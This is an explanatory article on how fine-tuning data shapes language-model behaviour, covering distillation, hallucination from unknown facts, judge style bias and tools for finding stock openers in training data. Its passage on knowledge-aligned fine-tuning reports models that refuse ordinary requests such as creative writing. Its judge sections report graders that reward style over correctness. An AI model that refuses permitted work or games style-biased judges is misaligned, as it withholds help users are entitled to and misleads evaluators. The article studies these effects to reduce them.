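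Lippmann and Yang explicitly reject reading this as proof that style is enough. The altered solutions still contained correct reasoning up to the answer. The study also has no group trained on ordinary GPT-4o solutions without the stock phrases, so it can't separate the effect of the phrases from the effect of seeing any working. With the same prompt and no training, GPT-4o's own score rose from 75.4% to 81.2%, a result that better isolates the effect of the layout.

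Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, examined why models can learn from solutions with wrong answers. They sampled solutions from a stronger model, sorted them by whether the final answer was right, and trained small models on each group. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the small models' accuracy rose from near zero to 16–21% after training on solutions with wrong answers, and to 34–38% with right ones.

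Chandra and colleagues give two reasons for the gain from wrong answers. A solution can contain many valid steps before it goes wrong, and model-written text is closer to what the student model would write. To test the second reason, they had a model paraphrase human-written solutions, and student models learned more from the paraphrases than from the originals. So wording affects how well a model learns, but the Countdown results show that correct content also matters a lot.

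*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) distinguishes the facts and calculations in a solution from the behaviour that organises them. An arithmetic slip makes the answer wrong but leaves the method intact. A student model that learns to write "Wait" and then check its last step has learned more than a phrase. Written reasoning does seem to help distilled models. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) compared models distilled from R1 with and without their written reasoning, and accuracy on MATH-500 was about 10% higher with it.

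Student models may still copy the length of their teachers' reasoning without learning which problems need more of it. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared the length of models' reasoning with the time people took on the same problems. The correlation was 0.64 for the teacher models and significantly lower for the distilled students, although the students' reasoning was long.

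### Confident answers about unfamiliar facts

A worked solution can help a model use what it already knows, but a factual demonstration may require something it has never learned. Suppose the training data answer "Where is Benedict located?" with "Hubbard County", and the base model doesn't know this. Training still raises the probability of a short, definite answer, in the same form as an answer about Paris, and nothing in the example marks the answer about Benedict as less certain.

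In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured the harm from fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know. They asked Google's PaLM 2 base model each question with ten different sets of examples, and each time recorded its most probable answer and 16 sampled ones. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

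The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes over the data, the unknown examples did little harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it answered fewer new questions correctly. A simple equation describes the pattern:

$$\text{Accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

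Here |*D*| is the size of the dataset, and each *N* is the number of known or unknown examples that the model has learned to answer. For a dataset that is half known and half unknown, the equation predicts 40.6% accuracy if the model learns only the known half and 36.4% if it learns everything.

The largest drop came from training only on facts the base model didn't know. Accuracy on questions it had reliably answered correctly before training fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracy and did not measure tone, but every training reply was a bare answer, so the training data contained no examples of expressing doubt.

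Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a model does instead of expressing doubt. Their explanation is that the model learns one "blind guess" for all unfamiliar questions, the distribution *P* that minimises the total loss over them:

$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_P\sum_{i\in\text{unfamiliar}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$$

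where *s*ᵢ is the training reply, or the reward in reinforcement learning. This is the same logic by which a model that can't tell prompts apart learns to use "Certainly!" as often as the data do.

In a multiple-choice experiment, Kang and colleagues made B or C the correct answer to every unfamiliar training question and spread the correct answers to familiar questions evenly over A to D. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved toward an even split between B and C.

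They also tested the stock phrase "I don't know" on trivia questions. They trained one model to give this reply to unfamiliar questions, and it used the phrase more often as test questions became less familiar. They trained another with the phrase just as often, but paired it with questions at random, and that model's use of the phrase was unrelated to familiarity. "I don't know" can therefore indicate ignorance or be only a habit, depending on which questions it is paired with in the training data.

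Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Each question had four options, and the model earned 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess earned −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining to answer also earned −3, but declined to answer them when doing so earned 0.

Training on long, detailed demonstrations may also make a model's answers less accurate. Ghosh and colleagues describe fine-tuned models that began with an accurate answer and then added invented details, apparently imitating the length and thoroughness of the training replies. A model trained on simplified versions of the same replies gave shorter answers and was less likely to invent details.

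### Keeping demonstrations within what a model knows

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) points out that earlier studies mainly tested short factual questions. In *Stick to What You Know* (2026), Becker, Kemmler and colleagues used 3,468 ordinary assistant replies from OpenAssistant. Their method, knowledge-aligned SFT, limits the factual claims in the demonstrations to those the base model already knows.

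In their most accurate method, Recall Rewrite, a stronger model splits each reply into separate claims and writes five questions about each factual claim. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. The stronger model then removes the unknown claims and keeps the style of the rest, or writes a refusal if too little is left.

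For Alibaba's Qwen3-4B base model, 79.4% of factual claims passed. Becker and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people. Evidence supported 36.0% of the claims after ordinary SFT and 56.2% after Recall Rewrite. Part of this improvement came from the model attempting less. It refused 252 requests instead of 4, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561.

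Another experiment varied the share of known claims. All the datasets had the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, and the other 1,777 replies differed only in which factual claims they contained.

| Known claims, as a share of factual claims in training | Biography requests refused | Claims with support |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The number of refusals in the training data can't explain why one model refused 214 times and another 4 times. The results of Kang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the detailed replies. If these contain only facts the model knows, it can learn to link refusing with not knowing. That link disappears when the detailed replies also contain many facts it doesn't know.

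The 50% dataset was hardly better than the 0% one, so a developer who removed only some of the unknown claims might see little benefit. But the all-known replies contained more claims on average (16.5, versus 12.6 in the 0% dataset), and the experiment covered only one base model and one set of prompts.

Recall Rewrite also caused false refusals. The model refused 30 of the 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing. In another set of questions, half were unanswerable because they mentioned invented concepts. The model refused 79% of these, up from 51% after ordinary SFT, but a slightly larger share of its refusals were mistaken.

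More demonstrations didn't solve the problem. Only 34.4% of claims about people were supported for a model trained on Tülu 3's much larger SFT dataset. Training after SFT may help more. Olmo 3's share of supported claims rose from 30.7% after SFT to 51.8% after reinforcement learning, while its refusals rose from 9 to 229.

### How judges miss the gap

Language models that act as judges can be as sensitive to style as crowdworkers. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues tested this in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) using Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular benchmark where a model judge compares replies with a baseline's. They asked the judge for an overall verdict and separate verdicts on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness.

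Across the models compared, the average correlation with the overall score over four judges was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness, and 0.11 for conciseness. These correlations don't prove that style drove the verdicts, because a judge that favors a reply may rate it highly on everything.

The researchers therefore also edited the highest-scoring model's replies. They changed one important fact in each reply by hand, and used GPT-4o mini to rewrite the replies in other ways without changing the facts. The table shows how much these edits lowered the model's score.

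| Change to every reply | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The comparison is a little unfair because the factual edit changed one claim, while the sarcastic edit changed the whole reply. Still, a judge that lowers scores by only 13% when every reply contains an important error is a poor measure of accuracy.

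Human preferences don't necessarily correct this. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with human votes on Chatbot Arena, but at only 0.40 with HELM, a collection of tests with fixed answers. These figures are rough because they cover so few models, but they are consistent with GPT-4o's preference for the LIMA-trained model's maths replies over those of a far more accurate model.

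The bias can also affect which demonstrations a developer chooses. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (ICML 2026) compared small models' own maths solutions with versions that a stronger model had polished. An AI judge often scored the polished solutions higher, yet small models trained on them could do worse than those trained on their own solutions. The researchers suggest that the stronger model's style was harder for the smaller models to learn. A developer who kept only the highest-scoring solutions could therefore end up with a weaker model.

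### When the format hides real ability

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model lacks a skill when it has only used the wrong format. Kung and Peng found a clear case in T0, the model that Sanh and colleagues trained on the P3 prompts. T0 scored 34.0% on classification tasks, worse than random guessing, but only 64.6% of its replies were permitted labels. Restricting it to those labels raised its score to 51.3%, higher than that of another model that had seemed better. An opener can matter even more. With a fixed opening, one base model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%.

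Fine-tuning can create this problem. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a LessWrong post, describes training models on other models' replies to ordinary chat prompts. The trained models mostly kept their scores on multiple-choice questions, but some did much worse on competition maths, especially the harder problems. This happened even when Qwen models learned from stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

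Qwen models normally set out maths with LaTeX and headings. After training on a small Llama model's chat replies, they stopped doing so. The researchers think the students had adopted a style of reasoning that they used badly. Two experiments support this:

- A little more training on the student's own earlier chat replies usually restored most of its maths ability, although these replies weren't aimed at the maths tests.
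- Starting a Qwen student's answer with text from its original version also helped, and much more than the same text helped Llama models.

The second comparison matters because a good start to a solution would help almost any model. Here the student also seems to have benefited from returning to its old style.

Not all of the lost ability came back. Even with 64 attempts at each problem, a Qwen model trained on Llama replies didn't quite match the original. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model also recovered only partly after full fine-tuning.

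### Telling the two apart

A good first test is a task that has fixed answers and that the demonstrations don't cover, such as Natural Questions for the copies of ChatGPT. Feuer and colleagues combined 19 such benchmarks on knowledge, safety and instruction following into one called SOS-Bench. The score should be compared with a simple baseline, such as random guessing among the permitted answers, because a model that has learned only the format may otherwise appear to have learned the task.

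Checking the final answer doesn't reveal whether the reasoning was sound. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) audited a medical model's reasoning step by step before and after distillation. Its answers became more accurate, but in most kinds of step, the share with factual errors rose by 15.6 to 20.4 percentage points. Many of the faulty steps looked plausible. For example, some named the right class of disease but exaggerated a link or ruled out a diagnosis for a false reason. Even when the model answered correctly both before and after distillation, its later reasoning contained more errors. A language model with access to the answers marked the steps, so specialists would need to check a sample.

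Testers can also change a problem's wording while keeping its meaning. Yang, Huang and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, cite the brittleness of fine-tuned maths models under altered inputs as a reason to doubt that their gains reflect real reasoning. But a lower score on restyled prompts doesn't prove that a skill is missing. Tülu 3 lost 14% of its accuracy on restyled reasoning questions, apparently because the style led it to skip its working. The tester should therefore also try the layout, opener or list of labels that suits the model best, because a recovered score would show that the model has the skill.

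Giving a model many attempts at each problem helps to distinguish a new skill from more reliable use of an old one. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) describes a small Qwen maths model trained on reasoning patterns that added no new knowledge. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but the range of problems it could solve at all didn't grow. In the paper's experiments, distillation extended this range only when it also taught the model something new.

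To test whether a model knows a fact, a tester can ask about the same claim in several ways, as Becker and colleagues did to check their training data. A model that has learned only the form of an answer is unlikely to answer consistently.

A student model can also match its teacher's score but be less cautious about answering. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) points out that two models with the same accuracy may fail on different questions, cite different evidence, or decline to answer in different cases. A developer who relies on the teacher to decline when it lacks an answer has to test the student for that separately, with questions that neither model can answer.

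## How can a dataset be checked for repeated wording?

Developers routinely search training data for duplicates. The usual tools compare whole documents or long passages, so they catch copied replies but miss stock openers. To find those, a developer has to count opening phrases directly and then check which kinds of prompt they follow.

### Exact copies

The simplest method gives each record a hash, a short code computed from its text. Identical records get the same code, so a program can keep one record per code and delete the rest. A single extra comma changes the code, so this method misses near-copies.

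*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) presents two stronger tools, built for the web text used in pretraining. The first finds passages of at least 50 tokens that occur word for word more than once. Comparing every pair of passages would take too long, so the program joins all the documents into one sequence and alphabetically sorts its suffixes, which are the stretches of text from each point to the end. The suffixes of "banana" sort into "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Suffixes that start with the same text end up next to each other, as "ana" and "anana" do, so one pass down the list finds every repeat.

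In C4, a large collection of web pages, one 61-word sentence occurred 61,036 times, and repeated passages made up 7.18% of the tokens. When a model trained on the original C4 wrote text without a prompt, 1.9% of its tokens belonged to long passages copied from the training data. The figure was 0.14% for a model trained on C4 with the repeated passages removed.

Lee and colleagues were cautious in choosing the 50-token minimum. Matches shorter than 10 tokens are common in ordinary text, and the 25-token matches they inspected were all genuine duplicates, so they doubled that length. This minimum makes sense for web pages, but the tool misses "Certainly! Here are some steps you can follow" however often it occurs. It can also miss whole replies. In a news dataset made of single sentences, 90% of the records had fewer than 50 tokens and could not match even if they were identical.

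### Shared word sequences and MinHash

The second tool finds documents that are almost the same. It lists every run of five consecutive words in each document and compares the lists. For documents with sets of sequences *A* and *B*, the Jaccard similarity is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

or the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. Computing this for every pair in a large dataset is impractical, so the program estimates it with a method called MinHash:

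1. A hash function turns each five-word sequence into a number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document.
2. The sequence with the smallest number is equally likely to be any of those in either document. The two documents therefore have the same smallest number with probability *J*.
3. The program repeats this with many hash functions. Lee and colleagues used 9,000, sorted into 450 groups of 20.
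4. If two documents agree on all 20 numbers in at least one group, the program compares them properly.

A pair with similarity *s* passes the last step with probability 1 − (1 − *s*²⁰)⁴⁵⁰, which is 99.5% at a similarity of 0.8, 30% at 0.7 and 0.04% at 0.5. For pairs that passed, Lee and colleagues calculated the actual Jaccard similarity and then the edit similarity, which falls as more tokens have to change to turn one document into the other. They counted a pair as near-duplicates if both were above 0.8.

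By this standard, 3.04% of C4 and 13.63% of a news collection were near-duplicates. Many were templates that a program had filled in, such as flight advertisements that differed only in the cities and dates. MinHash can therefore catch a template when the fixed text makes up most of the record.

A shared opener is a much smaller part of a record. If two 200-word replies share only their first 10 words, each contains 196 five-word sequences, of which six appear in both. The two replies have 386 different sequences in total, so their similarity is 6/386, or 1.6%. With the settings above, the chance that the program would even compare them is about 3 in 10³⁴. Lowering the threshold to 1% would not help much, because the program would then match any two replies that share a few ordinary phrases.

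### Comparing meanings

Two documents can also repeat the same content in different words. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, looked for such pairs with embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. Their method has four steps:

1. A pretrained model computes an embedding for each document.
2. A clustering program sorts the embeddings into groups, 11,000 of them for C4.
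3. Within each group, the program measures the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.
4. From each set of documents above a chosen similarity, the program keeps one and deletes the others.

Comparing documents only within groups greatly reduces the number of comparisons. For a collection of 440 million images, grouping reduced it by a factor of roughly 100,000.

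On C4, SemDeDup with a strict threshold mostly caught templated text in which a name or place had changed. With a looser threshold, it also caught different advertisements for the same brand of shoe. A small language model trained on the 80% of C4 that SemDeDup kept did about as well as one trained on the 96% that Lee and colleagues' MinHash tool kept. Abbas and colleagues adjusted SemDeDup's threshold by hand to get a dataset of the size they wanted, so the number of "duplicates" it found depended partly on how much data they chose to keep.

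Current pipelines often use both kinds of comparison. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which describes a language model for manufacturing, applied MinHash and then SemDeDup to its web text and removed about 80% of the documents. Two teams that both report using MinHash may have run quite different checks, depending on their settings. *ManufactuBERT* used 20 groups of 20 numbers. By the formula above, with 20 groups, a pair with similarity 0.8 has only a 21% chance of passing, compared with 99.5% under Lee and colleagues' settings.

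*CuraWeb* (2026) also compares word sequences first and embeddings second. In some groups of web documents, up to 99.96% were duplicates. The researchers found that the usual fixed cut-off, such as a cosine similarity of 0.95, deleted useful technical documents, so they used a weighted vote instead for pairs with a similarity between 0.90 and 1.00.

For fine-tuning data, developers may have a reason to skip the word-sequence step. *Fine-T2I* (2026) describes 5.6 million prompts, most of them written by language models, for training image generators. It avoided MinHash because MinHash might delete prompts that used the same frame to ask for different things. Instead, it compared embeddings and deleted one prompt from any pair with a similarity above 0.8. This keeps more kinds of picture in the data, but it also deliberately keeps the repeated frames, which could become triggers in demonstration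 data.

Embeddings are unlikely to reveal a stock opener either, because adding "Certainly!" to a reply hardly changes its meaning and so should hardly change a good embedding of the whole reply.

### The Self-Instruct filter

Datasets written by models need a check for repetition, because a model asked for new tasks tends to repeat earlier ones. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started *Self-Instruct* with 175 tasks written by people. They repeatedly showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the growing collection and asked for more. They kept a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing one was below 0.7.

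ROUGE-L depends on the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has *L* words and the texts have *m* and *n*, the usual form of the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2L}{m+n}$$

"Write a poem about autumn rain" and "Write a poem about a lost dog" share four words in order. Their score is twice that number divided by their 13 total words, or 0.62, which is low enough that the filter keeps both. A dataset can therefore pass the filter even if thousands of its instructions begin with "Write a poem about".

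*SeRL* (2025) still applies the 0.7 cut-off to model-written problems for reinforcement learning, along with limits on length and difficulty. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) reports that a cut-off of 0.7 discards about half of the instructions a model generates, and raises it to 0.85, which discards about 20%.

Stock openers pass this filter because it doesn't check the replies. Wang and colleagues checked the examples attached to each instruction separately, removing exact copies, identical inputs with different outputs, and obvious faults such as an output that repeated its input. None of these checks would catch replies that merely began alike, even if the replies to all 52,445 instructions began with the same word. The 50-token tool would not have helped, because the average reply was only 19 words long.

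### Counting openers

A developer can find stock openers by taking the first few tokens of every reply and counting how often each sequence occurs. Counting at several lengths is useful because "Certainly", "Certainly! Here" and "Certainly! Here are some steps" may have different sources. The same method works for closing sentences.

Counting phrases can reveal repeated wording. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) counted four-word phrases in two collections of model-written stories. "Once upon a time" occurred in 59.38% of the stories in TinyStories, the older collection. In SimpleStories, which was designed to be more varied, the most common phrase was "took a deep breath", which occurred in 7.49% of the stories.

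The entropy *H* of the openings, calculated in nats from each one's share of the replies, measures how varied they are. The effective number of openings is *e*^*H*, the number of equally common openings that would give the same entropy. In the invented dataset of 1,000 replies, "Certainly!" opens 740. If the other 260 all begin differently, there are 261 distinct openings, but the entropy is only 2.0 nats, equivalent to about 7.5 equally common openings.

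Entropy doesn't show whether an opener goes with a particular kind of prompt. For that, a developer can use lift:

$$\text{lift}=\frac{P(\text{phrase}\mid\text{kind of prompt})}{P(\text{phrase})}$$

A lift of 1 means the phrase is as common with that kind of prompt as in the whole dataset. "Certainly!" opens 90% of the coding replies, 10% of the others and 74% of all replies. Its lift is therefore 0.90/0.74 = 1.22 for coding and 0.10/0.74 = 0.14 for everything else.

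The lift of 1.22 looks modest because "Certainly!" is already so common overall. Even if it opened every coding reply, its lift could not exceed 1.35 at the same overall rate. The lift of 0.14 is a clearer warning, so a developer should look for low values as well as high ones. A rare phrase can have a high lift purely by chance. If it occurs only twice, both times in a source that makes up 1% of the data, its lift is 100.

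A phrase can also have a high lift for a dataset but appear in few of its records, so lift is only useful alongside the number of records involved. In Tülu 3's data, "elucidate" has a lift of about 7.4 for the coding dataset that supplies most of the word's uses, yet nearly all of that dataset's prompts don't contain it.

Shaib and colleagues apply essentially the same comparison to grammar. They call a sentence pattern spuriously predictive of a subject area when it is much more common there than in the whole dataset.

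### Diversity scores

Researchers often describe a whole dataset with a single diversity score. Three common ones work as follows:

- The share of distinct *n*-grams is the number of different *n*-word sequences divided by the total number of sequences.
- The compression ratio is the size of the text divided by its size after a program such as gzip has compressed it. Repetitive text compresses better and gets a higher ratio.
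- The Vendi score starts from a table of similarities between all the records and gives an effective number of different records. Ten identical replies score 1, and ten with nothing in common score 10.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 replies, each 200 words long, that share no word sequences. A developer then replaces the first 10 words of every reply with the same stock opening. The table shows that most scores change little. The Vendi score here uses the Jaccard similarity of five-word sequences.

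| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity between two replies | 0% | 1.6% |
| Distinct five-word sequences | 100% | 96.9% |
| Vendi score, out of 1,000 | 1,000 | 970 |
| Entropy of the openings, in nats | 6.9 | 0 |

The compression ratio would not change much either. These scores measure repetition across the whole text, and the opening is only 5% of the words.

*Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (Yang, Nan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such scores predict the quality of a fine-tuned model. The researchers built 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each from the same source, most of them by different methods of selecting varied examples. They trained Llama-3-8B on each dataset, scored the models on two chat benchmarks, and compared the results with 11 diversity measures.

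Measures of vocabulary were only weakly related to quality, because good and bad datasets used similarly varied words. Measures based on embedding distances did better in some cases, but the sum of all distances mostly reflects the most distant examples, so it can overlook large numbers of duplicates. Other distance measures gave low scores to datasets with many examples from areas such as maths and code, where embeddings are close together, although models trained on those datasets did well. Two coding questions can have similar embeddings and still teach different things.

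Yang and colleagues then designed a measure called NovelSum to correct these faults. It gives each example a novelty score and adds the scores up:

$$v(x_i)=\sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij}^{\alpha}\,\sigma_j^{\beta}\,d(x_i,x_j)$$

Here *d* is the distance between two embeddings. The weight *w* is 1 for the nearest other example, 1/2 for the second nearest, and so on, so close neighbours count most. The factor σ is larger in crowded areas, which stretches the small distances there. Both α and β are constants. NovelSum had a correlation of 0.97 with model quality.

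The reported correlation probably overstates how well NovelSum works. Yang and colleagues designed it after seeing where other measures failed on the same datasets. Some of those datasets consisted largely of duplicates, and such extreme cases make a high correlation easier to get. A further test on 25 datasets with a Qwen model is somewhat reassuring, but GPT-4 graded both benchmarks, and model judges can reward style more than accuracy.

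The study also doesn't show that varied openers make a better model. It tested neither opener entropy nor compression ratios, and changing a reply's opener would change its embeddings very little. Zhou and colleagues made many of LIMA's replies open the same way because uniformity seemed to help. Low opener entropy shows that a model trained on the dataset will learn a habit, but the developer still has to decide whether the habit is harmful.

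### Counting sentence patterns

Openers can share the same grammar even when their words differ. "Certainly! Here are some steps" and "Absolutely! Here are some ideas" both consist of an adverb, an exclamation mark, another adverb, a verb, a determiner and a plural noun. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) describes a way to count such patterns. A program labels each word with its part of speech, then lists the sequences of four to eight labels that recur most often, known as syntactic templates. The researchers' software library, diversity, also returns the matching text, so a developer can see which phrases share a pattern.

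*Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* used this method with six-label sequences and kept the 100 most common for each collection. Every story in TinyStories contained at least one of them, as did 88.9% of those in SimpleStories. This gap is much smaller than the one between the phrase counts, which were 59.38% and 7.49%. Long texts almost always contain a common grammatical pattern, so the share of texts with a template quickly approaches 100% as texts get longer. The number of templates per token distinguished the collections better, at 0.026 for TinyStories and 0.016 for SimpleStories.

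Counting patterns in the first sentence alone would make more sense for finding repeated openers. The method can still miss a very short opener such as "Sure," when the grammar after it varies. It also can't group openers that serve the same purpose in different words, such as "Great question!" and "I'm glad you asked." Yang and colleagues did not include template counts in their comparison, so it doesn't show whether the counts predict quality.

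### From a bad reply back to the data

All the methods so far start from the dataset. TURF, the tracing tool that Murray and colleagues used on Tülu 3, starts from a reply that someone considers bad. It first needs a catalogue of the training data:

1. A language model writes ten short descriptions of each prompt, such as "uses formal vocabulary", and ten of each reply, such as "provides code examples".
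2. An embedding model converts every description into numbers.
3. A clustering program sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" end up together.

Murray and colleagues first tried embedding whole prompts, but that mixed up subject and style. Short descriptions kept them apart. Given a bad reply and a rubric that defines the failure, the tool then works backwards:

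1. One judge model writes ten descriptions of the reply without seeing the rubric.
2. A second judge sees the rubric and picks the three descriptions most responsible for the failure.
3. For each of the three, the program finds the 1,000 most similar reply descriptions in the training data.
4. It looks up the prompts that go with those replies and counts how many fall into each group.
5. It sorts the descriptions of the user's prompt into the same groups. The suspected trigger is the one whose group has the highest count.

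The first judge works blind because a judge that has seen the rubric tends just to repeat it, with descriptions like "didn't follow instructions".

In one example, a user asks for an explanation of mergesort, a sorting algorithm, in ten words or fewer and without code, but the model gives a long answer full of code. Among the 1,000 matches, 847 prompts mentioned a programming concept, 312 mentioned Python and 3 were in Korean. The tool would therefore flag the programming concept as a possible cause.

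These counts favor very common features because the tool doesn't subtract or divide by each feature's background rate. If 30% of all the prompts in a dataset mentioned a programming concept, about 300 of 1,000 randomly chosen examples would too. Lift would correct for this. Before trusting a count, a developer could compare it with the feature's share of the whole dataset.

### Searching for bad replies

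TURF needs a bad reply to start from. SURF, the companion tool, searches for them and needs no access to the model's training data. The developer writes a rubric for one kind of failure and supplies a large pool of prompt descriptions, which Murray and colleagues took from Tülu 3's training prompts. Each round of the search has five steps:

1. The program draws up to five descriptions at random, and a language model writes a prompt that fits them all. It usually does this 360 times.
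2. The model under test answers each prompt.
3. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. Scores above 70 mean a clear failure.
4. The program adds the results to a list and keeps only the highest-scoring ones.
5. It gives each description *a* the weight below, and uses these weights to draw descriptions in the next round.

$$w(a)=\sum_j s_j\,\mathbf{1}[a\in A_j]$$

Here *s*ⱼ is the score of a listed prompt and *A*ⱼ is the set of descriptions that appear in it. If a description appears in three listed prompts with scores of 90, 80 and 70, its weight is 240. A description that appears in only one, with a score of 95, has a weight of 95, so the program will draw the first description about 2.5 times as often.

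A search typically lasts up to 20 rounds. Different searches settle on different kinds of prompt, so Murray and colleagues usually ran 15 at once. That could mean up to 108,000 prompts for one failure in one model.

The tool finds only failures that someone has thought to describe, and it searches with prompts similar to those in its pool. The judge's instructions also favour surprising replies. For a phrase as simple as "Certainly!", a developer could just collect replies to ordinary prompts and count how many contain it. The search is more useful for a phrase that appears only in response to an unusual kind of prompt.

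### Finding links nobody thought to look for

Calculating lift requires a list of phrases and a list of prompt types. Jiang and colleagues found a way to generate both lists automatically. They passed each text through a "reader", Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and used a sparse autoencoder to break the reader's internal states into 65,536 features. The reader doesn't have to be the model that wrote the text or the one that will be trained on it.

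A language model labeled about 61,500 features, each by describing the difference between ten phrases that activated the feature and ten that didn't. For each text, Jiang and colleagues recorded the highest activation of every feature, which shows roughly which of the labeled concepts occur in the text.

They then searched for pairs of features that occur together unusually often, using normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). This is the logarithm of the lift, adjusted so that it reaches 1 when two things always occur together:

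$$\text{NPMI}(a,b)=\frac{\ln\text{lift}(a,b)}{-\ln P(a,b)}$$

"Certainly!" and coding prompts occur together in 72% of the records, with a lift of 1.22, which gives an adjusted score of 0.60. The adjustment makes the link look much stronger than the lift alone does. To avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", the researchers kept only pairs whose labels had different meanings.

The researchers tested the method by hiding ten texts with planted correlations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 others. The method found the planted correlations. A language model that read the same texts and listed unusual correlations found them only sometimes, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts.

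On 10,000 examples from Tülu 3's data, the method linked features for maths, lists and LaTeX in the prompts with a feature for "hope" in the replies. This led the researchers to the closing line "I hope it is correct", which the language-model baseline had missed. A simple count of closing sentences would also have found the line, because it occurs in more than a tenth of Tülu 3's examples. The method was more useful for suggesting which prompts the line went with.

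The method has some limits for studying boilerplate. Taking the highest activation across a text loses the position, so a developer can't tell whether a phrase opened the reply or came in the middle. Analysing only the first sentence could solve this. The software also accepted no more than 2,048 tokens, which is too short for many reasoning traces. Goodfire, which supplied the autoencoder, had removed many features related to harmful content, so it may be a poor tool for studying refusals. There are also billions of possible pairs, and people still have to read the top results and decide which ones are meaningful.

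### An order for the checks

It makes sense to start with the cheap checks and use the expensive ones on whatever they leave unexplained:

1. Record where each example came from, and label the prompts by subject, language and format. Lift is impossible to calculate without labels.
2. Remove exact copies and near-duplicates of whole records, and read a sample of the deletions. Otherwise, a thousand copies of one reply may look like a stock phrase.
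3. Count the first one, three, five and ten tokens of the replies and their closing sentences, and calculate the entropy. Do this for each source as well as for the mixture, because a mixture can hide a source in which every reply opens the same way.
4. Calculate the lift of each common phrase for each label, and note how many records it involves.
5. Count sentence patterns in the openings, and search a sample for unexpected links between prompts and replies.
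6. Fine-tune a model on the data, search its replies for failures and trace them back.
7. Test each suspected trigger by editing prompts, or by changing the data and retraining.

Even all seven steps together will miss some repetition. Different definitions of a duplicate give different results, and *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) suggests that this is why deduplication never catches everything. Sampling can also miss rare habits. For example, a random sample of 10,000 records would include, on average, fewer than three of the roughly 250 examples that taught Tülu 3 to deny true inventions.

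Counting also can't reveal what a dataset lacks, such as the questions about real inventions in that case. To find such a gap, someone has to look at a common reply, think of similar prompts that should get a different one, and check whether the dataset contains any.

Finally, the habit may not come from the data being checked. The Qwen models in the *BLEUBERI* experiments started using "Certainly!" during reinforcement learning, although an audit of the reference answers would have found nothing wrong.

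## What reduces unwanted phrasing, and what does it cost?

A developer can make a stock phrase less common by changing the example replies, the training loss, or the prompts used during training, all of which require training the model again. The developer can also intervene while the finished model is writing, which is usually quick to try and easy to undo. Any of these methods can also remove something useful, such as a layout readers rely on or an opener that leads to better answers.

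### Filtering, rewriting and rebalancing the data

The simplest fix is to search the example replies for the phrase and remove or limit it. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes limiting apologetic phrases, emojis and exclamation marks, and OpenAI was still filtering words for creatures out of its training data in 2026.

Deleting every reply that contains a phrase can distort the mix of tasks in the data. In the invented dataset of 1,000 replies, "Certainly!" opens 720 of the 800 coding replies and 20 of the 200 others. Deleting all 740 would leave 80 coding replies and 180 others, so the share of coding replies would fall from 80% to 31%. Cutting only the word "Certainly!" would keep all 1,000 examples.

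Cutting a stock opening phrase works when the rest of the reply can stand alone. If the phrase states the decision, such as a refusal, someone has to write a replacement. Kim and Kim did this with rationale-only refusals, which made models slightly less safe.

Rebalancing keeps the phrase but breaks its link with one kind of prompt. Removing "Certainly!" from 640 of the coding replies would lower its rate there to 10%, the same as for other prompts, so detecting code would no longer help the model predict the opener. Reaching the same rate by adding examples would take 6,400 new coding replies without the opener. Adding examples is more practical for a rare habit, such as Tülu 3's denial of true inventions, or for a narrow set of prompts, such as the harmless requests that Xue and colleagues matched to harmful ones.

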